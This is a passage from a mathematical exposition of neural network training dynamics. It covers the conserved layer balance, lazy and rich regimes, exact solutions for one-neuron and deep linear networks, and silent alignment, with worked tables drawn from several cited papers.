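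The rich limit can accurately describe networks of moderate width. In a test with three hidden layers and ten CIFAR-10 images, the predicted kernels matched those of real networks almost perfectly from a width of about 500. Ten images make an easy test, but a larger test gave a consistent result. Convolutional networks with 250 and 500 channels had nearly the same loss curves at the same γ₀. Karkada's experiments suggest that conventionally parameterized networks may also behave like μP networks at moderate widths and learning rates, although their training becomes unstable when they are wide enough.

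Width can matter even less when training starts from very small weights. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, studied layers made of interchangeable units, such as neurons or attention heads. They proved that near zero weights, under mild conditions, the output of such a layer is approximately

f(x) = f₀(x) + Tr[W Wᵀ A(x)],

where f₀(x) is the output at zero weights, the columns of W hold the weights of the units and the matrix A(x) depends on the architecture and the input. The gradient with respect to W is 2A(x)W, so the kernel under plain gradient flow is

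Θ(x, x′) = 4 Tr[A(x) A(x′) W Wᵀ].

The kernel starts near zero and grows in proportion to the weights' second-moment matrix W Wᵀ, so its initial value is a poor guide to training. Both the output and the kernel depend on the units only through this matrix, whose size does not depend on the number of units. Ziyin and colleagues prove that, within this approximation, a much narrower layer can reproduce a wide layer's predictions on the training data at every step. The required width depends on the rank of the data. The approximation loses accuracy as the weights grow because it omits terms of third order and higher.

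## A linear network with one hidden neuron, solved exactly

In a wide network, the kernel can stay almost constant because each neuron contributes little to the output. With a single hidden neuron there is no such averaging. The kernel may hardly move or may change completely, depending on how the starting weights and learning rates divide the learning between the two layers. The network computes

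f(x) = a wᵀx,

where w is a vector of d input weights and a is a single output weight. It is linear in its inputs, with predictor β = aw. Doubling w and halving a leaves β unchanged, so infinitely many pairs of weights compute the same function, but they do not learn in the same way. Azulay and colleagues studied this network in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) to find which solution training reaches when many fit the data. Kunin and colleagues extended their analysis to more starting weights and also solved the motion over time.

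### The preconditioner and the balance

Let the two layers have learning rates η_a and η_w. The derivative of β = aw is w with respect to a, and aI with respect to w. The formula M = G P Gᵀ then gives

M = η_w a² I + η_a w wᵀ.

Training w produces the term η_w a² I, which can move β in any direction. Training a produces the term η_a w wᵀ, which can only stretch or shrink β along its current direction. Each layer learns faster when the other layer's weights are larger in magnitude.

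Gradient flow ties the two sizes together. Write g = Xᵀr for the gradient of the loss with respect to β. The weights follow

da/dt = −η_a wᵀg and dw/dt = −η_w a g.

Multiply the first equation by 2η_w a, and take the inner product of the second with 2η_a w. Both right-hand sides become −2η_a η_w a wᵀg, so η_w a² and η_a‖w‖² always change at the same rate. Their difference,

δ = η_w a² − η_a‖w‖²,

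therefore stays constant throughout training. The argument does not depend on the form of g, so it holds for any dataset and any differentiable loss.

Kunin and colleagues call a start with δ > 0 *upstream*, because the earlier layer w learns faster, and a start with δ < 0 *downstream*, because the later layer a does. A start with δ = 0 is *balanced*. δ depends on the learning rates as well as the weights. If a = 1 and ‖w‖ = 1, equal learning rates give δ = 0, but η_w = 10 and η_a = 0.1 give δ = 9.9. Changing only the optimizer preconditioner P therefore turns a balanced start into a strongly upstream one.

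### Removing the weights from the equation

The numbers η_w a² and η_a‖w‖² have a known difference, δ, and a known product, η_a η_w‖β‖². Their sum is therefore

κ = √(δ² + 4η_a η_w‖β‖²),

where κ is no longer the laziness measure of the previous section. It follows that η_w a² = (κ + δ)/2 and η_a‖w‖² = (κ − δ)/2. Since w points along β or directly against it, w wᵀ equals ‖w‖² β̂β̂ᵀ, where β̂ = β/‖β‖. Substituting gives

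M = (κ + δ)/2 · I + (κ − δ)/2 · β̂β̂ᵀ.

M has eigenvalue κ along β and (κ + δ)/2 in every direction perpendicular to β. The first eigenvalue controls how fast β changes length, and the second controls how fast it changes direction.

The equation dβ/dt = −M Xᵀ(Xβ − y) now contains only β, the data and the constant δ, so for given data, the initial β and δ determine the function's path. The formula requires β ≠ 0 because it uses the direction of β, which is undefined for a zero vector.

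The table follows M as ‖β‖ grows from 0.01 to 1, with both learning rates equal to 1.

| δ | Eigenvalue along β | Eigenvalue across β |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 → 10.2 | 10.0 → 10.1 |
| 0 | 0.02 → 2 | 0.01 → 1 |
| −10 | 10.0 → 10.2 | 0.00001 → 0.1 |

At δ = 0, M grows a hundredfold. At δ = 10, it grows by at most 2% and stays close to a multiple of the identity, so β moves almost as it would in ordinary linear regression. At δ = −10, the eigenvalue along β changes just as little, but β can hardly change direction.

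Whether δ is large depends on the task, because its effect on κ depends on the size of |δ| relative to 2√(η_a η_w)‖β‖. If the solution had length 100 instead of 1, κ would grow from 10 to about 200 in a network with δ = 10, and the kernel would be far from constant.

### The three regimes over time

To solve the motion exactly, Kunin and colleagues assumed whitened inputs, XᵀX = I, for which the unique best predictor is β* = Xᵀy. Let b be the length of β*, s the length of β, and φ the cosine of the angle between β and β*. With η_a η_w = 1 and a > 0,

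ds/dt = κ(bφ − s) and dφ/dt = b (κ + δ)/(2s) · (1 − φ²).

In the **upstream** regime (δ ≫ 0), both eigenvalues are close to δ, so β moves almost straight toward β* and its error decays like e^(−δt). The kernel barely changes, so training is lazy. The weight vector w can still rotate a lot. At δ = 10 and s = 0.01, w has length 0.003 and can change direction almost immediately, but it contributes only about 0.00001 to M, compared with 10 from the other term. The first-layer weights can therefore undergo a large relative change while the kernel stays nearly fixed. This may not hold in a ReLU network, where the direction of w also determines which inputs activate the neuron.

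**Balanced (δ = 0).** (κ + δ)/2 equals s, which cancels the s in the denominator. The cosine φ(t) is therefore tanh(bt + constant) whatever the length of β, but a short β takes a long time to grow. If b = 1 and β starts with length 0.001, perpendicular to β*, then at t = 2 the cosine is 0.96, but β has length 0.014 and the loss has fallen by less than 3%. The length reaches one half at about t = 4.1. In two dimensions, the kernel distance is 0.19 at t = 2 and 0.20 at the end of training. The kernel thus changes shape while the loss is almost flat, an effect known as silent alignment. It then grows about seventyfold with little further change in shape.

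**Downstream (δ ≪ 0).** The length s quickly settles at bφ, the best fit available in the current direction, and the kernel hardly changes while it does so. After that, the loss can fall only if β turns, and the cosine follows approximately

dφ/dt = b² φ(1 − φ²)/|δ|.

The turn takes time proportional to |δ|, and it changes the kernel drastically because nearly all of M lies along β. Kunin and colleagues call this a delayed rich regime. Someone who measured the kernel only during the initial rapid fall in the loss would wrongly classify the training as lazy.

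In an upstream network, η_w a² is at least δ, so a can never reach zero or change sign, and w must rotate if it starts out pointing the wrong way. In a downstream network, a can change sign instead. Kunin and colleagues proved that this happens at most once with whitened data. When a is zero, β is also zero and M has rank one, so the formula for M in terms of β fails there, although the weights still change smoothly.

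The exact solution for δ > 0 rests on the ratio ν = wᵀβ*/a. Differentiating it and using the conservation of δ gives, with both learning rates 1,

dν/dt = b² − δν − ν².

This is a Riccati equation with a known solution in exponentials. The output weight then follows da/dt = a(ν + δ − a²), which also has an explicit solution once ν is known. In downstream networks, ν becomes infinite if a crosses zero, in which case Kunin and colleagues solve for 1/ν instead.

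### Exact solutions against simulated kernels

Kunin and colleagues checked these solutions by simulating gradient flow in two dimensions with β* = (0, 1), starting from β = (−1, 0.5) for every δ. The predicted length, angle and kernel distance matched the simulations over time. For whitened data, the distance between two kernels equals the distance between the corresponding matrices M, so the formula directly gives the final kernel distance.

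The next table uses the equations to calculate how long training from this starting point takes to remove 90% of the initial loss. It compares this time with the time predicted by assuming the kernel stays frozen at its initial value.

| δ | Exact time | Fixed-kernel forecast | Final kernel distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.00005 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| −10 | 17 | 7.5 | 0.78 |

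The upstream network is faster partly because its M is larger, an effect that a higher learning rate could reproduce in the balanced network. The forecast errors arise independently of this effect, because β starts at the wrong angle and first becomes shorter, which reduces the eigenvalue that controls how fast it turns. At δ = −10 this eigenvalue falls about sixfold during the initial fit. By t = 0.3 the loss has dropped from 0.625 to about 0.39, and the kernel distance is still below 0.001. The fixed-kernel forecast is accurate up to that point but is later off by more than a factor of two.

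### Several hidden neurons

For a linear network with one hidden layer and h neurons, Kunin and colleagues showed that M is a sum of one-neuron matrices, each with its own conserved δₖ. With a single output,

M = Σₖ [(κₖ + δₖ)/2 · I + (κₖ − δₖ)/2 · β̂ₖβ̂ₖᵀ],

where βₖ = aₖwₖ is the contribution of neuron k. If every δₖ is large and positive, M is close to a multiple of the identity and training is lazy, as before. If every δₖ is large and negative, each neuron can only stretch or shrink its own βₖ. With at least as many neurons as input coordinates, pointing in different directions, these stretches can add up to any predictor. No neuron has to turn, and the delayed rich phase disappears. With fewer neurons than coordinates, it generally remains.

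The same reasoning applies to networks with several outputs. If the hidden layer is narrower than the input but at least as wide as the output, training is lazy throughout only from upstream starts. If it is narrower than the output but at least as wide as the input, training is lazy throughout only from downstream starts. If it is at least as wide as both, training is lazy for large δₖ of either sign. As all the δₖ approach zero, training becomes rich regardless of the widths.

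Large imbalance also tends to speed up training in wide networks, since κₖ is at least |δₖ|. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) reports an experiment with 500 input coordinates, 500 hidden neurons and 100 training examples. With the same step size, the more unbalanced networks converged faster, and the balanced network, which started from the same predictor, was the slowest. So in linear networks, the conditions that favor feature learning also tend to slow training.

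### An exact solution at any width

In *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network*, Xu and Ziyin (2024) solved a related model with any number of neurons, for training inputs that all lie on one line through the origin. The network is f(x) = γ Σᵢ aᵢ wᵢᵀx, where γ is an output factor. The dataset is equivalent to a single example with a scalar input x and a label y. Each wᵢ changes during training only in its component along the line, vᵢ.

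The solution uses two combinations of each neuron's weights:

pᵢ = ½(√η_a vᵢ + √η_w aᵢ) and qᵢ = ½(√η_a vᵢ − √η_w aᵢ).

Under gradient flow, all the pᵢ grow or shrink by one common factor, and all the qᵢ change by its inverse. The product pᵢqᵢ therefore stays constant, and it equals −δᵢ/4, where δᵢ is the neuron's balance computed with vᵢ in place of wᵢ. Let α(t) be the square of the common factor, and let p̄ and q̄ be the averages of pᵢ² and qᵢ² over the h neurons at the start. The output is then

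f = γ x h (α p̄ − q̄/α) / √(η_a η_w).

One number, α, describes the training of the whole network. It moves steadily from 1 to its final value, on a timescale t_c given by

1/t_c² = η_a η_w γ² x² y² + 4 x⁴ γ⁴ h² p̄ q̄.

The term with y depends on the target, and Xu and Ziyin attribute it to feature learning. The term with p̄q̄ depends only on the inputs and the initialization, and it dominates when the kernel is fixed.

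For one neuron with γ = 1, the formula reduces to 1/t_c = x²κ/2, with κ evaluated at the solution. Xu and Ziyin's loss omits the factor ½. With that factor included, the error eventually decays at the rate 2/t_c = x²κ, which is the kernel that Kunin and colleagues' M produces for a single input. The two solutions agree wherever both apply.

### Three mechanisms of feature learning

The output depends on the lengths of the vectors a and v, which collect the weights of all the neurons, and on ζ, the cosine of the angle between them. Xu and Ziyin showed that ζ rises throughout training, falls throughout or stays constant, which leads to three mechanisms.

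- In *alignment*, the layers become more parallel. For a positive target, this always happens if the initial output has the wrong sign.
- In *disalignment*, they become less parallel. This happens when the layers start nearly parallel and the initial output is too large.
- In *rescaling*, the layers change in length. If they start exactly parallel, this is the only mechanism available.

Rescaling usually accompanies the other two, because α controls both the lengths and the angle. The kernel on the training data depends only on the lengths, so alignment affects this kernel only through the growth that comes with it.

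In one of Xu and Ziyin's settings, with 10,000 neurons, standard normal weights, x = 1 and y = 2, the choice of γ determines whether the kernel stays nearly fixed or moves. Suppose the output starts at exactly zero and the two learning rates are equal. With γ = 1/√h, the formula gives a final ζ of 0.02, and the kernel grows by 0.02%. The layers stay almost perpendicular, but they are long enough for a tiny alignment to produce the required output. With γ = 1/h, ζ reaches 0.89 and the kernel grows by 124%. Both growth factors equal √(1 + y²/(γh)²), which matches Bordelon and Pehlevan's infinite-width theory for a linear network with γ₀ = 1/(γh). Here the expression also holds at finite width, provided that p̄ = q̄.

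Xu and Ziyin observed the same qualitative patterns in networks with four nonlinear activation functions, including ReLU. In a four-layer ReLU network trained on handwritten digits, neighboring layers also became more aligned, except when the initial weights were large. They suggest that poor alignment helps explain why large initial weights often hurt test accuracy. As evidence, they trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 photographs, starting from weights of several different scales. Every run fitted the training data perfectly, but runs with larger initial weights ended with larger weights and worse test accuracy. This evidence is indirect because a network that starts with larger weights may well end with larger ones whether or not its layers align.

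### The phase diagram

The formula for t_c can also be used to classify the common scaling schemes. Xu and Ziyin let the width, output factor, initial variances and learning rates grow or shrink as powers of one large quantity. If t_c diverges, the network never learns, and if it goes to zero, training with finite steps becomes unstable. There is always a learning rate that keeps t_c of order 1. With that learning rate, the network is in the kernel phase if the initialization term in 1/t_c² dominates the target term and p̄/q̄ approaches 1. Otherwise it learns features.

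| Scaling | γ | Initial variance of a, w | Learning rate | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTK | 1/√h | 1, 1 | 1 | kernel |
| Mean-field | 1/h | 1, 1 | h | feature learning |
| Xavier | 1 | 1/h, 1/h | 1 | feature learning |
| Kaiming | 1 | 1/h, 1 | 1/h | kernel |
| Large output factor, fixed h | γ → ∞ | 1, 1 | 1/γ² | kernel |

The standard Xavier and Kaiming initializations are not tied to one phase, because a suitable γ and learning rate can put any initialization in the feature-learning phase. Xu and Ziyin tested this on two-layer ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10. Moving the Kaiming network into the feature-learning phase raised test accuracy by about 5%, and moving the Xavier network into the kernel phase lowered it by about 10%.

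The theory also predicts how fast the relative movement of the weights shrinks with width in the kernel phase. The predicted exponents were 0.5 for NTK scaling, 1 for Xavier and 2 for Kaiming, and the measured ones were 0.47, 1.08 and 1.93. The close match is good evidence that the scaling rules extend beyond linear networks and data on a line, though it does not test the full solution for α(t).

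### Where the two analyses differ

In both analyses, a strong imbalance makes the initial kernel large compared with the change that learning requires. If η_w a² and η_a v² differ greatly in size, pᵢ² and qᵢ² are nearly equal for every neuron, so p̄/q̄ is close to 1. Xu and Ziyin therefore recommend balancing the two layers to obtain feature learning.

They find no delayed rich phase, however, because their inputs all lie on a line. A downstream neuron can usually fit such inputs by changing a alone, without turning, so the small eigenvalue of M perpendicular to β does not matter. In Kunin and colleagues' setting, the neuron has to turn because the inputs span several dimensions.

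The definitions of laziness differ as well. On a line, every entry of the training kernel grows by the same factor, so the kernel distance is zero in all of Xu and Ziyin's runs, even the one in which the kernel grew by 124%. Their definition of the kernel phase also requires the kernel's size to stay constant.

| | Kunin and colleagues | Xu and Ziyin |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | one for the exact solution | any number |
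| Inputs | any for M, whitened for the motion over time | on one line |
| Measure of kernel change | shape only | shape and size |

A network with many neurons trained on general data may have no closed-form solution. Xu and Ziyin point out that such networks can have far fewer conserved quantities than weights.

### When the balance is not conserved

Both solutions rely on conservation laws that hold only for gradient flow. Suppose that gradient descent takes steps of size η in both layers, on whitened data, and write z = β − β* for the remaining error. As Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, shows, one step changes the balance to

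δ_new = (1 − η²‖z‖²) δ − η²(‖w‖²‖z‖² − (wᵀz)²).

The factor in front of δ shrinks any imbalance as long as the steps are not too large. The last term is zero when w is parallel to the error and otherwise decreases δ, shifting the balance toward the downstream side. Both effects are of order η². With η = 0.01 and an error of length 1, the shrinkage is only 0.01% per step.

Strongly unbalanced networks stay lazy only if the gradient descent steps are small enough. For a single input x = 1, gradient descent is stable near a solution only if ηκ < 2. With η = 0.5 and β* = 1, this requires |δ| < 3.5. A network that starts close to a solution with δ = 4 is just outside this limit. Its error first oscillates and grows, which reduces δ until the oscillation dies out, by which point δ is about 2.9 according to Hofmann's approximation. If the network starts too far outside the limit, this recovery can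 fail.

Beneventano and Woodworth (2025), in *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow*, studied Xu and Ziyin's model with finite steps and a single scalar input. They proved that, below a certain step size, every neuron ends with an imbalance that is smaller than under gradient flow but never exactly zero. They also found that a smaller imbalance slows convergence, which gives the imbalance more time to shrink. They warn against relying on gradient flow to predict which solution gradient descent reaches.

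Noise in the labels can make the drift continue indefinitely, because the error never vanishes. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analyzed wide two-layer linear networks trained with σ randomly added to or subtracted from a label at each step. The neurons start with input weights of length about 1 and much smaller output weights, so they are downstream, with δₖ near −1. The noise makes the output weights oscillate, which gradually shrinks the input weights and brings the layers closer to balance. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their conditions, every neuron leaves the lazy regime after a number of steps proportional to 1/(σ²η²). Halving the step size quadruples that number, so the effect vanishes in the limit of gradient flow. They define leaving the lazy regime by how far each neuron's input weights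 have moved, not by how much the kernel has changed.

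## Deep linear networks: how depth shapes the preconditioner

Adding layers to a linear network does not enlarge the set of functions it can compute, because a product of matrices is still a matrix. Any effect of depth on training must therefore come through the induced preconditioner M. Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, used linear networks to separate the effect of depth on training from its effect on what a network can represent. They found M in closed form for any number of layers, provided the layers start balanced.

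### The end-to-end equation

A linear network with N weight matrices computes f(x) = Bx, where B = W_N ⋯ W₂W₁ has one row per output. Let ∇L be the gradient of the loss with respect to B, and give all layers a learning rate of 1. The layers are balanced if

Wⱼ₊₁ᵀ Wⱼ₊₁ = Wⱼ Wⱼᵀ

for every pair of neighbors, which is the matrix version of δ = 0. Arora and colleagues' theorem states that B then follows

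dB/dt = −Σⱼ (B Bᵀ)^((N−j)/N) ∇L (BᵀB)^((j−1)/N),

where j runs from 1 to N. A fractional power of a positive semidefinite matrix keeps the eigenvectors and raises each eigenvalue to that power. The proof has four steps.

1. By the chain rule, the gradient for layer j is (W_N ⋯ Wⱼ₊₁)ᵀ ∇L (Wⱼ₋₁ ⋯ W₁)ᵀ.
2. Comparing neighboring layers gives Wⱼ₊₁ᵀ (dWⱼ₊₁/dt) = (dWⱼ/dt) Wⱼᵀ. Adding each side to its own transpose shows that Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ and WⱼWⱼᵀ change at the same rate, so balanced layers stay balanced.
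3. Balance simplifies the products of layers. With two layers, B Bᵀ = W₂W₁W₁ᵀW₂ᵀ = (W₂W₂ᵀ)², so W₂W₂ᵀ = (B Bᵀ)^(1/2). With N layers, the product of the layers above layer j, multiplied by its own transpose, equals (B Bᵀ)^((N−j)/N). The layers below j give (BᵀB)^((j−1)/N) in the same way.
4. The product rule writes dB/dt as a sum over layers of (W_N ⋯ Wⱼ₊₁)(dWⱼ/dt)(Wⱼ₋₁ ⋯ W₁). Substituting steps 1 and 3 gives the theorem.

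To read off M, take the singular value decomposition of B, which writes B as a sum of terms σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ with perpendicular unit vectors uᵣ on the output side and vᵣ on the input side. The eigenvectors of M are the matrices uᵣvₛᵀ, with eigenvalues

Σⱼ σᵣ^(2(N−j)/N) σₛ^(2(j−1)/N).

If B has singular values 8 and 1, the eigenvalues are as follows.

| Layers | Both vectors from σ = 8 | One from each | Both vectors from σ = 1 |
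|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 48 | 21 | 3 |

A network with more layers moves faster along directions already strong in B. The hidden widths do not appear in the equation. Arora and colleagues checked both points on a regression problem with 2,565 gas-sensor readings, each with 128 features. Networks with hidden layers of 1 and 100 neurons converged in nearly the same way. When they multiplied a one-layer model's gradients by the predicted M, its training curves closely matched those of two- and three-layer networks, even though those networks took finite steps and started only approximately balanced.

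### One output

With a single output, B is the row vector βᵀ and the preconditioner reduces to

M = ‖β‖^(2−2/N) (I + (N−1) P_β),

where P_β = ββᵀ/‖β‖² projects onto the direction of β. For N = 2 this is the balanced one-neuron formula of the previous section.

We can also understand the formula layer by layer. In a balanced network with one output, every layer has a single nonzero singular value, u = ‖β‖^(1/N). Training one layer changes β at a speed proportional to the product of the other N − 1 layers' squared singular values, which is u^(2N−2) = ‖β‖^(2−2/N). As in the one-neuron network, the first layer contributes the identity matrix. Each later layer receives only the one signal from the first layer, so it contributes P_β.

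Depth therefore adds a factor ‖β‖^(2−2/N), which acts as a step size that grows with the predictor's norm, and a term (N−1)P_β, which speeds up movement along β by a factor of N relative to movement perpendicular to it. The table shows both eigenvalues as ‖β‖ grows from 0.01 to 1.

| Layers | Eigenvalue along β | Eigenvalue across β | Growth of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | none |
| 2 | 0.02 → 2 | 0.01 → 1 | 100-fold |
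| 3 | 0.0065 → 3 | 0.0022 → 1 | 460-fold |
| 4 | 0.004 → 4 | 0.001 → 1 | 1,000-fold |

Arora and colleagues compare the first effect to an adaptive learning rate and the second to momentum. The comparison with momentum depends on starting near zero, because the current β is then the sum of all movement so far, and speeding up movement along β favors directions that training has already taken. M does not store past gradients, and if β starts far from zero, the extra speed favors the starting direction, whether or not it is useful.

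### Why no added loss term gives the same flow

A natural guess is that depth is equivalent to training the one-layer model on a modified loss, for example with a penalty added. Arora and colleagues proved that this is impossible for one output and N > 2, as long as the gradient of the original loss is continuous near β = 0 and nonzero there. (The argument also needs at least two input coordinates, since in one dimension every continuous function is the derivative of another.)

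The proof uses a closed loop. If M∇L were the gradient of some function, its integral along any closed path would be zero, because the function would return to its starting value. Near β = 0 the gradient of the loss is roughly a constant vector, which can be taken to have length 1 and direction e. Consider a path that moves in a straight line from −Re to −re, follows a half circle of radius r to re, continues straight to Re and returns along a half circle of radius R. On the straight parts the path runs along β, where M multiplies the gradient by N‖β‖^(2−2/N). On the half circles it runs across β, where the factor N is missing. The total is

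(2N/(3 − 2/N) − 2) (R^(3−2/N) − r^(3−2/N)).

The first bracket is 0 for N = 2, but 0.57 for N = 3 and 1.2 for N = 4. For small enough loops, the gradient varies too little to cancel this total.

Two-layer networks are an exception for some losses. For example, with squared error and whitened data, the balanced two-layer flow is exactly plain gradient flow on ⅔‖β‖³ − ‖β‖βᵀβ*, where β* is the best predictor. The difference between this objective and the original loss depends on the labels, so it is not a penalty that could be chosen in advance.

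The theorem concerns the whole path of training. The endpoint can still minimize a simple function. Kunin and colleagues showed that, in the rich regime, a deep linear network that fits its training data ends at the solution with the smallest value of

N/(N+1) · ‖β‖^((N+1)/N) − ‖β₀‖^(−(N−1)/N) β₀ᵀβ,

where β₀ is the initial predictor. The first term favors a short β and the second favors the initial direction. The weight on the initial direction is ‖β₀‖^(1/N), so if ‖β₀‖ = 0.01 it is 0.1 for two layers and 0.32 for four. At the same initial predictor length, deeper networks are more influenced by where they start.

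### Several outputs and unequal layers

For two layers, the equation extends to networks that are not balanced. Kunin and colleagues considered weights for which

W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = δI,

so that every hidden neuron has the same balance δ and no two neurons are coupled. They required as many hidden neurons as outputs if δ is positive, or as inputs if it is negative. With both learning rates equal to 1, the predictor then follows

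dB/dt = −(B Bᵀ + δ²/4 · I)^(1/2) ∇L − ∇L (BᵀB + δ²/4 · I)^(1/2).

Setting δ = 0 recovers the two-layer case of Arora and colleagues' theorem. When |δ| is much larger than the singular values of B, each square root is close to |δ|/2 times the identity, so the flow is approximately gradient flow for linear regression, sped up by a factor of |δ|.

Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, call such networks λ-balanced, with λ in the role of δ. They solved the gradient flow exactly for whitened inputs and a hidden layer whose width equals the smaller of the input and output dimensions. Their method tracks W₁ᵀW₁, W₂W₂ᵀ and W₂W₁ as blocks of one matrix, which obeys a matrix Riccati equation. This equation generalizes the scalar one we used to solve the one-neuron network. The blocks determine the network's output and its kernel.

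The solution is easiest to interpret if the initial singular vectors of B already match those of the target. They then stay fixed, and each singular value σ moves toward its target σ* independently:

dσ/dt = √(4σ² + δ²) (σ* − σ).

For δ = 0, the curve is a sigmoid. It starts almost flat because the rate 2σ is initially small, and then rises steeply. For large |δ|, the curve approaches its limit exponentially at rate |δ|, as it would with a fixed kernel.

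Suppose the target has singular values 3 and 1, and the network's corresponding singular values both start at 0.001. When the network is balanced (δ = 0), it learns the stronger component first. The larger singular value reaches half its target at t = 1.3, when the smaller is at 1.4% of its own target, and the smaller reaches half at t = 3.5. When the network is unbalanced with δ = 10, both reach half their targets at about t = 0.07 because it learns the two components at nearly the same rate.

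Braun and colleagues showed in 2022 that balanced linear networks fail at *reversal learning*, in which a trained network must learn the opposite of its first task. To do this, the network's singular values must pass through zero, where the equation gives a zero rate of change if δ = 0. The exact flow therefore never crosses zero, and simulations escape only slowly, through rounding errors. If δ ≠ 0, the rate is at least |δ| times the remaining error, and Dominé and colleagues proved that relearning then succeeds.

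A layer can learn task structure even when the kernel is fixed. As |δ| grows, the layer with large weights acts as a scaled identity and dominates the kernel, which stops changing. The layer with small weights still aligns with the task, but its contribution to the kernel shrinks as 1/|δ|. Dominé and colleagues call this the semi-structured lazy regime. Someone who looked only at the kernel would miss the learned structure, which could matter if later training rescaled the layers.

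For three or more layers, no similar closed form is available for general imbalances. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*, bound the error of using the balanced formula instead. If ε is the largest imbalance between neighboring layers, the relative error in M is of order ε/‖β‖^(2/N). The imbalance stays constant under gradient flow, so the balanced formula becomes more accurate as the predictor grows.

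### Silent alignment

In the one-neuron network, the kernel changed shape while the loss was almost flat. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) named this effect silent alignment in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* and asked whether a network that learns features can still end up as a kernel method, with a kernel learned from the data.

It can if the kernel stops changing shape before the outputs move much. Suppose that from some time on, K(t) = g(t) K_∞, where K_∞ is the final kernel and g(t) is a growing number. Measuring time by the integral of g turns dr/dt = −K(t) r into the equation for a fixed kernel K_∞. The fixed-kernel solution then applies, with the final kernel in place of the initial one. If the outputs are still close to zero when the shape settles, the trained network's predictions are approximately

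f(x) = k_∞(x)ᵀ K_∞⁻¹ y,

which is kernel regression with the final kernel. Atanasov and colleagues proved that the error vanishes as the initial weights shrink.

Small balanced linear networks with whitened inputs approach this behavior. While β is small, the gradient of the loss stays close to −β*, so dβ/dt ≈ Mβ*. The shape of M depends only on the direction of β, and the formula for M determines how fast β turns relative to how fast it grows. If β starts less than 90 degrees from β*, the sine of the angle between them shrinks in proportion to ‖β‖^(−1/N). If β grows a thousandfold while the loss is nearly flat, the sine shrinks by a factor of 32 with two layers, 10 with three and 5.6 with four. β aligns more closely with β* before fitting in shallower networks because depth speeds up growth along β more than it speeds up turning.

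Atanasov and colleagues reached a related result by comparing timescales. Let b be the length of β* and σ the scale of the initial weights. With two layers, alignment takes about 1/b regardless of σ, while fitting begins only after about (1/b) log(b/σ²), so alignment finishes well before fitting begins if σ is small enough. With N > 2 layers, both times grow as σ^(−(N−2)), so they differ only by constant factors, although alignment still came first in their simulations.

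The same power of σ makes deep networks train slowly from small initial weights. If b = 1, every layer starts with singular value 0.1, and β already points in the direction of β*, then the equations predict that β reaches half its final length at t = 2.3 with two layers, 9.1 with three and 50 with four. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, a four-layer network that started near zero made no visible progress for about 65,000 iterations, and an eight-layer one still seemed stuck after 100,000. Starting each weight matrix near the identity solved the problem. This initialization is balanced but keeps ‖β‖, and therefore M, away from zero.

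Residual networks achieve something similar by adding each layer's output to its input. In *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) analyzed such linear networks with random weights and random data. When the layers' contributions kept a constant size, the best learning rate shifted by several orders of magnitude as the network became deeper. Dividing each contribution by the square root of the depth kept the best learning rate nearly constant and gave the training dynamics a well-defined limit at infinite depth.

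Several outputs make silent alignment harder to achieve. The slowest alignment must finish before the fastest fitting begins, which for two layers requires

1/σ_min ≪ (1/σ_max) log(σ_max/u₀²),

where σ_min and σ_max are the smallest and largest singular values of the target and u₀ is the initial layer scale. If these singular values differ by a factor of 10, σ_max/u₀² must be far above e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

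Unwhitened data break the effect in a different way. The first layer initially aligns with Σβ*, where Σ is the input covariance matrix, because directions with more variance produce larger gradients. It must later turn toward β*, which changes the kernel's shape while the loss is falling.

In this case, a linear network with one output still learns the same function as regression with its final kernel. When the initial weights are vanishingly small, β stays in the span of the training inputs. Regression with the kernel from any point in training, or even with the plain kernel xᵀx′, would then give the same solution, the β with the smallest norm that fits the data. Agreement with the final kernel is therefore not evidence of silent alignment in these networks.

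Nonlinear networks are a more informative test, because different kernels generally give different predictions. Atanasov and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones. The kernel aligned with the labels by about t = 50, but its size and the loss began to change only around t = 300. Regression with the final kernel matched the network's predictions on new images, but regression with the initial kernel did not. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the final kernel's match worsened as they made the data less white, though it remained much better than the initial kernel's.

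### Does depth speed up training?

Arora and colleagues concluded that depth can accelerate training even when it adds no expressive power. Their example uses a loss equal to the fourth power of the error and two training inputs, (1,0) and (0,1), with labels y₁ and y₂, where y₁ is much larger than y₂.

In a one-layer model the two coefficients evolve independently. The gradient grows as the cube of the error, so the large initial error in the first coefficient means the learning rate must stay below 2/y₁². At that rate the second coefficient barely moves. In a two-layer network, M is small at first, which keeps the first coefficient from overshooting. Once the first coefficient has reached y₁, ‖β‖ is large and so is M, and the larger M speeds up the second coefficient. Under further assumptions about the starting point, the second coefficient's effective learning rate is at least y₁/(4ε₁)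 times the largest one possible without the extra layer, where ε₁ is the initial size of the first coefficient. For y₁ = 1,000 and ε₁ = 0.1, this factor is 2,500.

The example depends on the loss. For squared error, the largest stable learning rate of a one-layer model does not depend on the size of the error, so large early errors do not impose a limit on the learning rate that depth could relax. Arora and colleagues found the same contrast in their gas-sensor experiments when they chose the best learning rate separately for each depth. Depth slowed convergence slightly with squared error but made it much faster with the fourth-power loss, where a three-layer network also beat the optimizers AdaGrad and AdaDelta, though not Adam, applied to the one-layer model.

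### Hard and easy tasks under squared error

Watanabe and colleagues found a different route to acceleration that works for squared error. It requires a task with many coefficients to learn, so that the predictor keeps growing throughout training. In their model, the covariance matrix of the inputs has eigenvalues λᵢ proportional to i^(−a), and the target's coefficients β*ᵢ are proportional to i^(−c). The number

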